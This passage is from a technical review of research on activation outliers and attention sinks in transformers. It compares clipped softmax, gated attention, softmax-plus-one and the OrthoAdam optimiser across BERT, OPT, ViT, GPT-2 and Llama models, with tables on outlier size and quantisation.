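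$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial o} \cdot (v_s - \bar{v})$$

where $o$ is the head's output. The factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ never reaches zero. But it shrinks in proportion to the weight that remains on the other tokens, so it is ten times smaller at 0.001 than at 0.01. The other factors can be zero, and they also determine the direction. A nonzero softmax derivative is therefore not enough to guarantee that the gap keeps widening.

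Normalisation weakens the gradient further. Raising an outlier by 1 increases its normalised value by about 0.019 when the outlier is 100, but by only about 0.00002 when it is 1,000. Under plain gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient, an outlier would almost stop growing long before it reached 1,000.

Guo and colleagues' theory agrees about the logits. They showed that once the sink's value vector is small and constant, the gap $\alpha$ grows as

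$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

One factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ comes from softmax, as above. The second arises because the unwanted contribution from the other tokens is shrinking, which leaves less error to correct. At this rate, reducing the leftover weight from 0.01 to 0.001 would take about 100 times as much training. In their small model, the gap first grew roughly logarithmically, then sped up, and levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

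In a three-layer model trained with Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, the opening marker's hidden state instead grew linearly in size. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still produce a normal-sized step. When Guo and colleagues switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, the sinks remained but the large hidden states disappeared. The large hidden states also disappeared when the researchers kept Adam but replaced softmax with ReLU, which can output exact zeros.

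In this small task, the outliers appeared only with both softmax and Adam. Bondarenko and colleagues mention only softmax in the fourth step of their argument, although they trained their own models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They may be right that the outliers keep growing, even though a persistent softmax gradient is only part of the reason.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence of such growth in OLMo-7B, a large open language model, by examining versions saved during the first 449,000 steps of training. On a short test prompt, attention to the sinks in layer 24 rose quickly and then stayed between 90% and 100%, while the size of the first token's hidden state continued to rise linearly. Most of the growth happened after the attention weights had almost stopped changing, which fits the arithmetic. However, this evidence comes from one prompt and one layer.

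The evidence from BERT is less direct. Puccetti and colleagues studied checkpoints of a BERT-base model trained for two million steps. The harm from removing its outlier dimensions grew until about one million steps, then varied from one checkpoint to the next. The outliers could have kept growing after that point without becoming more important.

### Correlation and other explanations

The evidence in this part of the 2023 paper is correlational. Outliers, attention and small value vectors occur on the same tokens, but several explanations predict this. The 97% figure fits the word-frequency explanation about as well as the no-op one. The vision model is more helpful because word frequency cannot explain its outliers.

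The direction of causation is also uncertain. When Guo and colleagues removed the first layer of a small model with large hidden states, the sink's logits and value vector returned to normal. Like the zeroing of BERT's outlier dimensions, this result shows that a trained model uses its outliers to form sinks, but it doesn't show that the need for sinks made the outliers grow.

Some of the paper's results suggest that other parts of the network matter too. The third step attributes the outliers to feed-forward blocks, but Bondarenko and colleagues found distinct outliers in the vision transformer right after the patch embeddings, before any attention or feed-forward block. When they added a LayerNorm at that point and kept ordinary softmax, the maximum infinity norm fell from 359 to 81 and the average kurtosis from 1,018 to 25, while accuracy rose slightly from 80.75% to 80.98%. Most of the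 outliers' size in this model therefore disappeared without any change to attention, although training could still have shaped the embeddings to help later heads do nothing.

Applying weight decay to the LayerNorm gains also had a large effect in OPT-125M, a small language model with Meta's OPT design. Weight decay steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and training does not apply it to these gains by default. Turning it on, again with ordinary softmax, reduced the maximum infinity norm from 340 to 88 and raised perplexity only from 15.84 to 15.96. However, the average kurtosis did not fall, and the perplexity of the quantised (W8A8) model rose from 21.2 to 39.5.

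Extra attention also doesn't always come with outliers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that tokens at structural boundaries in a text received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens, but their median magnitude in the massive-activation dimensions was about the same, at 0.71 compared with 0.73 for content tokens. This is consistent with the 2023 argument, which concerns heads that put nearly all their attention on a few tokens. Giving one token 1.7 times the weight of another requires a logit only 0.53 higher.

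Bondarenko and colleagues tested the causal claim by training new models with clipped softmax and gated attention.

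## Clipped softmax and gated attention, the first tests

Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes to attention that let a head output almost nothing without a sink. Clipped softmax turns small attention weights into exact zeros. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can come close to zero. If the 2023 argument is right, models trained from scratch with either change should develop much smaller outliers.

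Bondarenko and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, OPT-125M and the vision transformer ViT-S/16. They trained the two language models on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, in sequences of 128 tokens for BERT and 512 for OPT. They trained the vision model on ImageNet. They trained each model in the main comparison twice, with different random seeds.

### How clipped softmax works

Clipped softmax stretches the ordinary softmax weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

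$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\quad \gamma \le 0$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are the ends of the stretched range, and the researcher chooses them before training. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$, the formula is ordinary softmax. When $\gamma$ is negative, any softmax weight below

$$\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma}$$

becomes exactly zero. (The paper's text omits the minus sign, which would make the cut-off negative.) When $\zeta$ is above 1, weights above $(1-\gamma)/(\zeta-\gamma)$ become exactly one. A small change to a clipped weight has no effect on the output, so the weight passes no gradient back to the logits. This was meant to stop the outliers from growing.

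The best setting for BERT was $\gamma = -0.025$ and $\zeta = 1$, which sets attention weights below $0.025/1.025$, or about 0.024, to zero. A head that attends evenly to 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so with clipping it outputs exactly zero instead of an average of the value vectors. The head can therefore perform a no-op by attending evenly, without a sink, a small value vector or a wide range of logits.

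The clipped weights no longer have to sum to one. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $k$ tokens and ignores the rest, its clipped weights sum to $1.025 - 0.025k$ for $k$ up to 41. The sum is 1 for a single token, 0.775 for ten and 0.525 for twenty. A head that attends to many tokens therefore produces a weaker output, and no head can draw on more than 40 tokens.

Another possible drawback is that a head receives no gradient from a token whose weights are all clipped. Heads should be close to this state at the start of training, when the logits are small and attention is nearly even. This evidently does not prevent BERT from learning, because the trained model performs well.

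### How much clipping BERT needs

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base with several values of $\gamma$, keeping $\zeta$ at 1. The second column gives $\alpha$, their name for $-\gamma$ times the sequence length of 128. When $\alpha$ exceeds about 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly across all tokens becomes a no-op.

| $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
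|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 0 | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| −0.003 | 0.38 | 4.46 | 688 | 2,149 | 636 |
| −0.005 | 0.64 | 4.44 | 407 | 1,963 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 1.28 | 4.35 | 198 | 1,581 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 1.92 | 4.37 | 38.9 | 165 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | 3.20 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 5.12 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 85 | 4.65 |

At the best setting, the maximum norm fell from 735 to 21.5 and perplexity improved from 4.49 to 4.39. Quantising this model raised its perplexity to 4.52, nearly as good as the original model's 4.49 at full precision. These results are much stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because only the attention function changed between the models.

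Clipping at the top of the range had no such effect. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1.03$, the norm was 741 and the W8A8 perplexity 1,469, about the same as with ordinary softmax. Adding $\zeta = 1.03$ to $\gamma = -0.03$ didn't help either. The norm was 22, compared with 20 for clipping at zero alone. The no-op argument predicts this. When only the top is clipped, a sink can receive a weight of exactly one, but the other tokens keep small positive weights and still pass gradients. In their 2026 survey, Su and colleagues attribute the effect of clipped softmax partly to a limit on the largest attention weight, but this experiment doesn't support that explanation.

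The table fits one part of the 2023 argument less well. The argument's fourth step is that outliers keep growing because softmax can never output an exact zero. Every negative $\gamma$ makes exact zeros possible, yet at $\gamma = -0.003$ the norm stayed at 688. At that setting, a sink with a weight of 0.62 is enough to push 127 equally weighted competitors below the cut-off, which takes a gap of only 5.3 between the sink's logit and the others. Real competitors would be unequal and would need a wider gap, but still a finite one.

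The norm fell most steeply between $\alpha = 0.64$ and $\alpha = 1.92$, around the point where a head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. This suggests that the need for a sink matters more than the lack of exact zeros. With weak clipping, a head still has to send its attention to some token, and that token still needs a small value vector. The earlier arithmetic on normalisation also suggested that very large outliers serve mainly to keep that vector small.

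### Adjusting for sequence length

The average attention weight is $1/T$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens, so a fixed $\gamma$ clips more in long sequences than in short ones. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore suggested setting

$$\gamma = -\frac{\alpha}{T}$$

and looked for a range of $\alpha$ that works at any length. They trained a six-layer BERT on sequences of 32 to 256 tokens, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 8. Values between 2 and 4 greatly reduced the outliers at every length while keeping perplexity good.

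With $\zeta = 1$, the cut-off is $\alpha/(T+\alpha)$, so a token needs roughly $\alpha$ times the average weight to avoid being clipped to zero. The useful range of $\alpha$ therefore has a lower and an upper end. When $\alpha$ is below about 1, uniform attention still produces an output. At $\alpha = 8$, a head can use at most about an eighth of the tokens.

The range is less dependable than this experiment suggests. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, trained a small BERT at different sequence lengths with $\alpha = 3.2$. The maximum norm was 25 at 64 tokens, 49 at 128, and 252 at 256. At 256 tokens, quantisation raised the perplexity from 5.23 to 9.28.

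### How the gate works

Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged and adds a separate control on each head's output:

$$\text{sigmoid}(G(x)) \odot \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication of each token's output by its own gate value. In the simplest version, head $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and its gate for token $t$ is

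$$\pi_{i,t} = \text{sigmoid}(w_i \cdot x_{i,t} + b_i)$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is a slice of the block's input, 64 numbers long in BERT-base. Each head has its own weights and uses them for every token. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to that token, whatever its attention weights are.

This linear gate needs 65 parameters per head, or 780 for the 12 heads of a BERT-base layer. Across the whole model, the gates add less than 0.009% to the parameter count. Each gate uses only a twelfth of the hidden state, so Bondarenko and colleagues also tried two larger designs. One replaces the linear formula with a small network with a hidden layer of 4 or 64 units. The other computes all 12 gates from the full hidden state, which takes 9,228 parameters per layer.

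A gate's initial bias determines how open it is at the start of training. A bias of 0 gives a gate value of 0.5, and a bias of about 2.2 gives 0.9. When the gates started almost fully open, the models behaved much like models without gates and developed strong outliers, perhaps because training closed the gates too slowly. When the gates started almost closed, the outliers were small but the models performed badly, even before quantisation. The useful starting gate values ranged from about 0.25 to 0.9 for the six-layer BERT and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the vision transformer.

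Like softmax, a sigmoid never reaches exact zero. A gate value of 0.01 requires an input of about −4.6, and 0.001 requires about −6.9. If gates remove outliers, this is further evidence that exact zeros are not essential for removing them. Gates have the advantage of letting a head shrink its whole output with one number, computed without comparing tokens. A nearly closed gate also shrinks the gradient that reaches the head's softmax.

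### Gates in BERT

The gated models had much smaller outliers than ordinary BERT, although the simplest gate was clearly worse than clipping.

| BERT-base | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| Linear gate, starting at 0.5 | 4.48 | 177 | 652 | 5.13 |
| Linear gate, starting at 0.75 | 4.49 | 71.4 | 262 | 4.88 |
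| Gate with 4 hidden units | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| Gate with 64 hidden units | 4.49 | 117 | 507 | 4.77 |
| Gate using the full hidden state | 4.49 | 58.3 | 334 | 4.67 |

In their main table, Bondarenko and colleagues report the gate with 4 hidden units. It has 3,180 parameters per layer, about four times as many as the 780-parameter gate they describe in the main text. Training with it took 119 hours, compared with 98 for the linear gate, 94 for clipped softmax and 93 for ordinary attention. The norms varied a lot between runs (the norm of 39.2 has a standard deviation of 26), so the ranking of the gates is uncertain, but all the gates reduced the outliers without harming perplexity.

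Clipped softmax and gated attention gave the same result in BERT through different mechanisms. Both also have side effects. Clipping blocks gradients and weakens broad attention, while a gate adds parameters and another nonlinear step. But it is hard to see why these different side effects would each remove outliers, whereas the no-op explanation accounts for both results.

Plots of the trained models' heads also fit this explanation. With clipping or gates, heads still left some tokens unchanged or updated them only partly, but without strong outliers. However, the plots show only a few examples, and the study does not measure how many attention sinks remained.

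Hu, Chang and colleagues (2024) independently found the same pattern in *Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models*. When they retrained BERT, the maximum norm was 256 with ordinary attention, 33.6 with clipping and 34.1 with gates. Perplexity before quantisation was 6.24, 6.12 and 6.23 respectively. Liao and Monz also confirmed the benefit of clipping for BERT-base, using a larger batch and a learning rate seven times higher. Clipping reduced their norm from 3,857 to 79 and perplexity from 4.71 to 4.51.

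The W8A8 score of 1,294 overstates how much quantisation has to harm ordinary BERT, because it comes from a quantiser that sets the range of each weight tensor by its smallest and largest values. With only 6-bit weights, but with ranges chosen to minimise the squared error, the same kind of model scored 6.49. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that the narrower weight ranges also happen to shrink the activation outliers. In this setting, clipped softmax scored 4.56 and the gate 4.71, so both kept an advantage, but a far smaller one.

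### Shorter inputs and new tasks

Perplexity at the training length is only one measure of performance. When Liao and Monz fine-tuned their unquantised BERT-base models on the GLUE language tests, the average score was 81.7 with ordinary softmax and about 68 with clipping. Clipping lowered the sentence-similarity score on STS-B from 85.3 to 41.8, but lowered the MNLI score by only about two points.

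The researchers suspected that sequence length was the cause, because BERT had trained only on full sequences of 128 tokens, while GLUE inputs vary in length. To check this, they gave both models shorter pieces of Wikipedia and measured how often each model predicted the missing words correctly. The clipped model was slightly better at 128 tokens (69.0% compared with 68.4%) but worse at 32 tokens (57.0% compared with 59.4%).

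The fixed cut-off could explain this. At $\gamma = -0.025$, a head that attends evenly to all tokens is a no-op only if the input has at least 41 tokens. With 20 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.05, which is above the cut-off, and the clipped weights sum to 0.525. A head that had learned to do nothing by attending evenly would instead add about half the average value vector to the hidden state.

Liao and Monz explain it through the sum of the weights, which they calculate as $\zeta + (T-1)\gamma$ by assuming that nothing is clipped. That assumption cannot hold for this model, because the formula gives −2.175 at 128 tokens and clipped weights are never negative. But their remedy also changes the cut-off with the sequence length, because they hold the calculated sum constant and derive $\gamma$ from the actual number of tokens.

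This "normalised" clipped softmax raised the average GLUE score to 73.8, recovering less than half of the loss. Differences in length therefore probably explain part of the loss, but the rest is unexplained. Clipped softmax maintains BERT's perplexity at its training length but not its GLUE scores after fine-tuning, so the 2026 survey by Su and colleagues is too general in describing the method as maintaining task performance.

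### OPT and the causal mask

Clipped softmax failed in OPT-125M, which generates text from left to right. In the main results, the norm fell from 340 to 63.2, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. Perplexity worsened from 15.84 to 16.29, and perplexity after W8A8 quantization worsened from 21.2 to 37.2. Bondarenko and colleagues said they had no explanation for the failure.

The main comparison also mixes two training set-ups. The clipped model and the best gated model had weight decay on their LayerNorm gains, while the ordinary model did not. As described earlier, this weight decay greatly reduces the norm even with ordinary softmax. The appendix makes it possible to compare like with like:

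| OPT-125M | Weight decay on gains | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | no | 15.84 | 340 | 1,777 | 21.2 |
| Linear gate, starting at 0.25 | no | 15.50 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary attention | yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.5 |
| Clipped, $\alpha = 4$ | yes | 15.86 | 83.1 | 17,174 | 84.6 |
| Clipped, $\alpha = 12$ | yes | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,727 | 37.2 |
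| Linear gate, starting at 0.25 | yes | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.0 |

Most of the apparent drop from 340 to 63.2 came from weight decay. Clipping itself took the norm from 87.7 to 63.2, and the 87.7 has a standard deviation of 32, so the reduction may not be real. There are no results for clipping without weight decay. The gate cut the norm about tenfold both with and without weight decay, and improved perplexity in both cases.

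The causal mask may explain why clipping works in BERT but not in OPT. Liao and Monz point out that each token in OPT attends to a different number of tokens, while the original method uses the same $\gamma$ for all of them. With $\alpha = 12$ and 512 tokens, clipping sets attention weights below about 0.023 to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore produces a no-op only from position 44 onwards, and earlier tokens still need a sink. Near the end of the sequence, the same cut-off prevents a head from using more than 43 of the 512 tokens. A smaller $\alpha$ would ease this limit but leave more of the early tokens without an easy no-op. With $\alpha = 4$, evenly spread attention is clipped to zero only from position 129 onwards.

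This could also explain the strange rise in kurtosis. A kurtosis of 19,727 is roughly what one extreme entry in 20,000 would produce. The output of an OPT-125M attention layer has about 393,000 entries for a full sequence, so about 20 of them would be extreme. A kurtosis of 2,080 would correspond to about 190 extreme entries. Clipping may have removed the outliers from most tokens and left them on a few early ones. This is a guess from the arithmetic, since the results do not identify the tokens.

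If the causal mask is the problem, adjusting $\gamma$ to each token's position should help. Liao and Monz did this and got a perplexity of 15.86, or 18.3 with W8A8 quantisation, both much better than with the original clipping. But the norm was still 241. Their setting corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only about 0.1, which puts the cut-off at about a tenth of the even weight, so the method barely clips. Performance recovered mostly because the method was close to ordinary softmax. When they scaled up to OPT-350M, the quantised model was significantly worse than one quantised with ordinary softmax. These experiments therefore don't show that a position-dependent cut-off can be strong enough to remove OPT's outliers and still keep its performance.

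Hu and colleagues also found that gates work in OPT-125M and clipping does not. Gates reduced the norm from 92.8 to 13.7 and improved perplexity from 15.97 to 15.68. With clipping, the W8A8 perplexity was still 30.8. Clipping lowered kurtosis in their experiment, from about 23,300 to 9,700, so the rise in the 2023 experiment may depend on training details or on where in the network the researchers measured it.

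### The vision transformer and its extra LayerNorm

The main results for ViT-S/16 have a similar problem. The norm falls from 359 to 73.7 with clipping and to 79.8 with gates, but both of these models had a LayerNorm after the patch embeddings, and the ordinary model did not. As described earlier, that LayerNorm accounts for most of the drop by itself.

| ViT-S/16 | Extra LayerNorm | Accuracy | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 accuracy |
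|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | no | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -0.003$ | no | 80.24% | 69.3 | 25.6 | 78.71% |
| Linear gate, starting at 0.25 | no | 80.62% | 86.0 | 23.4 | 79.16% |
| Ordinary attention | yes | 80.98% | 81.1 | 24.5 | 79.62% |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -0.0001$ | yes | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| Linear gate, starting at 0.5 | yes | 81.01% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82% |

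With the LayerNorm in place, neither method makes a clear difference to the norm or to accuracy. The clipped model in the main results hardly clips, because its cut-off is 0.0001, about a fiftieth of the weight each of the 196 patches would get if attention were spread evenly. In a shorter experiment without the LayerNorm, the same $\gamma$ lowered the norm only from 426 to 380, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

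The rows without the LayerNorm are better evidence for the no-op argument. In those rows, changing attention alone reduced the norm to between a quarter and a fifth of its original value and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Some of this model's outliers arise before any attention, so a change to later layers can affect them only through training. If these early outliers also shrank, the model was probably producing them for its attention heads to use. But the norms in the table come from the outputs of the attention layers, so they do not show what happened at the embeddings.

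The amount of clipping that worked also differed between the vision model and BERT. In the shorter experiment, $\gamma = -0.003$ brought the norm down to 99, although the corresponding $\alpha$ of about 0.6 is too low to make uniform attention a no-op. At $\gamma = -0.01$, where $\alpha$ is about 2 and high enough to do so, the norm was 391. At $\gamma = -0.03$ it was 197, and accuracy fell from 78.8% to 70.3%. These results do not fit the explanation that outliers disappear once a head needs no sink, which fits the BERT results well.

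Replication has been poor here too. Hu and colleagues found that the norm was 272 with ordinary attention, 258 with clipping and 269 with gates. The gated model's accuracy was about seven points lower, at 69.9%, although it varied considerably between runs. They averaged their measurements over every component of each layer rather than measuring only the attention output, which could explain a difference in the norms but not the loss of accuracy.

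They also tried clipped softmax and gated attention on a time-series forecasting model that had little to gain from either, since it had no serious outliers (its kurtosis was about 3 and its norm about 5). Clipping raised the model's mean squared error from 0.360 to 0.553, while gates raised it to 0.380.

### Larger models and fine-tuning

Bondarenko and colleagues tested only gates in larger OPT models, presumably because clipping had already failed in the small one. In the 350-million-parameter model, gates reduced the norm from 253 to 65.4 and kurtosis from 2,689 to 261. Perplexity improved from 13.19 to 13.01. After quantisation, perplexity was 14.4 with gates and 37.5 without them.

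Results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model were more mixed. Gating cut the norm from 428 to 67.2 and kurtosis from 2,756 to 444, while perplexity rose slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. Under W8A8, the ordinary model was useless, with a perplexity of 990. The gated model did far better, but its perplexity still rose from 12.21 to 29.95. "Quantizable Transformers" describes the gates as very effective in both larger models, but a loss this large means the 1.3-billion-parameter model's activations are still not easy to quantise.

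The degradation from quantisation thus grew with size, from 3% in the best gated 125-million-parameter model to 11% at 350 million and 145% at 1.3 billion. The two larger models had almost the same maximum norm, so this measure cannot explain the difference between them. Kurtosis was higher in the largest model, but Liao and Monz found that neither measure tracks W8A8 performance well in OPT. The largest model tested was also small for a language model, and later groups tried gates in much larger ones.

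Both methods normally require training from scratch, which is expensive, so Bondarenko and colleagues tried adding gates to Meta's pretrained OPT-1.3B. They set each gate to start at 0.5 and multiplied it by 2, so that the heads' outputs were initially about the same. They then fine-tuned the model for 4,000 steps, with a small penalty on large feed-forward outputs to help shrink the existing outliers.

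Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the norm was 50.9 instead of 79.3, kurtosis was 665 instead of 2,086, and perplexity was 29.18 instead of 29.46. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the gates, because the penalty acts directly on the size of activations and the paper does not report whether the ordinary model had it too. The paper also gives no result for the quantised model, although the method was meant to make quantisation easier.

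Evan Miller, who objected to both clipping and gates, proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of softmax instead, which would also let a head do nothing.

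## Softmax-plus-one and the optimiser as a rival cause, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, a month after the 2023 paper appeared, the software developer Evan Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, agreed that softmax causes outliers but proposed a much smaller repair. He added 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

When all the logits are very negative, softmax-plus-one lets all the weights, and therefore the head's output, tend to zero, whereas ordinary softmax still makes the weights sum to one. The ratio between any two tokens' weights is the same under both functions.

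Since $e^0 = 1$, the added 1 works like an extra token whose key and value vectors are both zero. Its logit is 0 for every query, and attention to it adds nothing to the output. This effectively gives every head a sink outside the text. Miller nearly called the function "ghostmax" because of this extra token.

Miller wrote that he was "99.44% sure" that adding one to the softmax denominator would end the feedback loop causing the outliers. He had not run any experiments, and he asked readers to try the change and report the kurtosis and infinity norms.

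Miller also told readers to ignore the two earlier fixes. He objected that clipped softmax has a zero gradient. This is true of the clipped weights, but Bondarenko and colleagues intended it, because they blamed softmax's permanent gradient for the outliers' growth. Softmax-plus-one keeps a nonzero gradient everywhere, which Miller counted as an advantage. If Bondarenko and colleagues were right about the gradient, his fix would leave part of the cause in place.

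He objected that gated attention adds "millions of new parameters". This is wrong for the models in the 2023 paper's main comparison. In BERT-base, the linear gate adds 9,360 parameters, and the largest gate tested, with 64 hidden units per head, adds about 608,000. By the same formula, linear gates would add about 132,000 parameters to LLaMA2-7B. Larger gates would add millions to a model of that size, with 4.2 million for a gate that reads the full hidden state and 8.5 million, or about 0.13% of the total, for one with 64 hidden units per head.

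### The fix still needs a range of logits

Softmax-plus-one removes the need for a sink token, but not the need for large logits. If $n$ tokens all have the logit $s$, their total weight is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{n e^{s}}{1 + n e^{s}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = -\ln n + \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With 128 tokens, a total weight of 0.01 under softmax-plus-one requires every logit to be about −9.4. Ordinary softmax requires the same gap of about 9.4, the only difference being that the gap is relative to the sink's logit instead of a fixed zero. For 4,096 tokens, the softmax-plus-one logits must be about −12.9.

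The added 1 also has little effect when the logits are near zero, as they are early in training. With 128 logits of 0, the real tokens still receive 99.2% of the weight. A head must therefore learn to lower all its logits before it can use the added 1 to attend to almost nothing.

This may still be easier than making a sink, because a head no longer needs to single out one token or give it a tiny value vector. For example, if the layer that produces the keys has a bias, that bias adds the same amount to all of a query's logits. Softmax-plus-one, unlike ordinary softmax, does not cancel this shift, so the model could use it to switch the head off without an outlier. If very large outliers serve mainly to keep the sink's value vector small, as suggested earlier, softmax-plus-one should reduce them a good deal.

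### Tests on GPT-2 and Llama models

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the proposal by training language models from scratch on web text, in sequences of 256 tokens. They used GPT-2 designs with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a Llama 2 design with 130 million. They began with two comparable GPT-2 models, in which the first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-plus-one.

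They concluded that softmax-plus-one stops the first token from dominating attention but does not remove the outliers, and that the two phenomena are unrelated. They attributed the outliers to the Adam optimiser and designed a replacement called OrthoAdam. The table gives their results for the 130-million-parameter GPT-2. The "first token on top" column shows the share of query-head pairs in which the first token gets the most attention.

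| Softmax and optimiser | Perplexity | First token on top | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 515 | 142 |
| Plus-one, Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 | 175 | 144 |
| Ordinary, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 | 446 | 20 |
| Plus-one, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 318 | 262 | 10 | 7.3 |

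The second row does not support the claim that sinks and outliers are unrelated. Softmax-plus-one alone cut the first token's largest activation by 84%, bringing it close to the level of the other tokens, which hardly changed. In the terms used here, it removed most of the massive activation and left the widespread outlier dimensions. In the 60-million-parameter model, the first token's largest activation likewise fell from 1,856 to 305, while that of the other tokens fell only from 267 to 259.

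OrthoAdam alone had nearly the opposite effect in GPT-2. Kurtosis on the other tokens fell from 142 to 20, but most of the outliers on the first token remained. This is good evidence that outliers on the first token and outliers on other tokens have at least partly different causes.

The Llama 2 model does not fit this division. Its kurtosis on the other tokens was 170 with neither change, 170 with OrthoAdam alone and 181 with softmax-plus-one alone, but fell to 6.9 with both. Removing the widespread outliers in this model therefore required both changes.

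### Larger models and quantisation

At the two largest sizes, Kaul and colleagues compared the ordinary model only with one that had both the softmax and optimiser changes, so these results can't separate their effects. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on the others. The largest activation on the first token fell from 56,798 to 182, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. The paper's abstract reports that the first token's "attention proportion" fell from 65% to 3.3%, meaning the share of cases in which that token ranks highest, not its share of attention.

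The whole hidden state has grown, and no dimension stands out. With a kurtosis of about 3, an activation of 182 is not an outlier, because the other values must be large too. In the 350-million-parameter model, which has 1,024 dimensions, the largest activation was still 388. If the values are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of a little over 100.

That should make the model much easier to quantise. Kaul and colleagues tested several formats:

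| Model | Softmax and optimiser | Full precision | Coarse 8-bit | Fine 8-bit | 4-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | Ordinary, Adam | 22.89 | 46.49 | 23.07 | 680 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Plus-one, OrthoAdam | 22.78 | 23.21 | 22.83 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Ordinary, Adam | 13.44 | 45.05 | 13.68 | 3,578 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Plus-one, OrthoAdam | 13.33 | 13.45 | 13.34 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Ordinary, Adam | 17.39 | 43.61 | 17.69 | 21.5 |
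| Llama 2, 130M | Plus-one, OrthoAdam | 17.31 | 20.85 | 17.38 | 19.7 |

The numbers are perplexities. The changes help greatly with the coarse format, which uses one step size for each whole tensor, including each layer's outputs. The fine format gives each channel its own step size, and the ordinary models lose little with it, so the changes have little left to improve.

The 4-bit column is less relevant to activations because it covers quantisation of the weights only. Outliers in the weights can account for failures at 4 bits, and Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights write to the outlier dimensions. But 4-bit quantisation can also fail for other reasons. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports a training run in which 4-bit performance collapsed while the kurtosis of the weights was falling.

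The improvement persisted with longer inputs and further training. With 1,024-token sequences, coarse quantisation raised the perplexity of the modified 130-million-parameter model by 0.41 and that of the ordinary one by 15.85. After the researchers fine-tuned models of this size to follow instructions, the increases were 0.02 for the modified model and about 12.7 for the ordinary one. The changes slowed training by 9% to 20% at sizes up to 350 million parameters and used slightly more memory.

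### How Adam can favour single dimensions

The no-op argument explains why a sink token might carry a strong signal, but not why that signal is concentrated in one or two dimensions. Each block multiplies the residual stream by matrices, so if we rotated every hidden state and undid the rotation in every matrix, the model would compute the same thing, except where normalisation or biases treat the coordinates separately. A strong signal could therefore point in any direction and be spread over hundreds of dimensions.

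Nelson Elhage and colleagues discussed this puzzle in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), a blog post. According to Kaul and colleagues, they ruled out limited numerical precision as the cause. This leaves the optimiser as an obvious suspect, because Adam also treats the coordinates separately. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

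$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameter, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for the first few steps. A steady gradient therefore moves a parameter by about $\eta$ per step, however small the gradient is.

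Adam's update depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of $(1, 0)$, Adam's first step has length $\eta$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, and Adam moves by $\eta$ along each axis, a step of length $1.41\eta$. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases, so it does not favour any coordinate.

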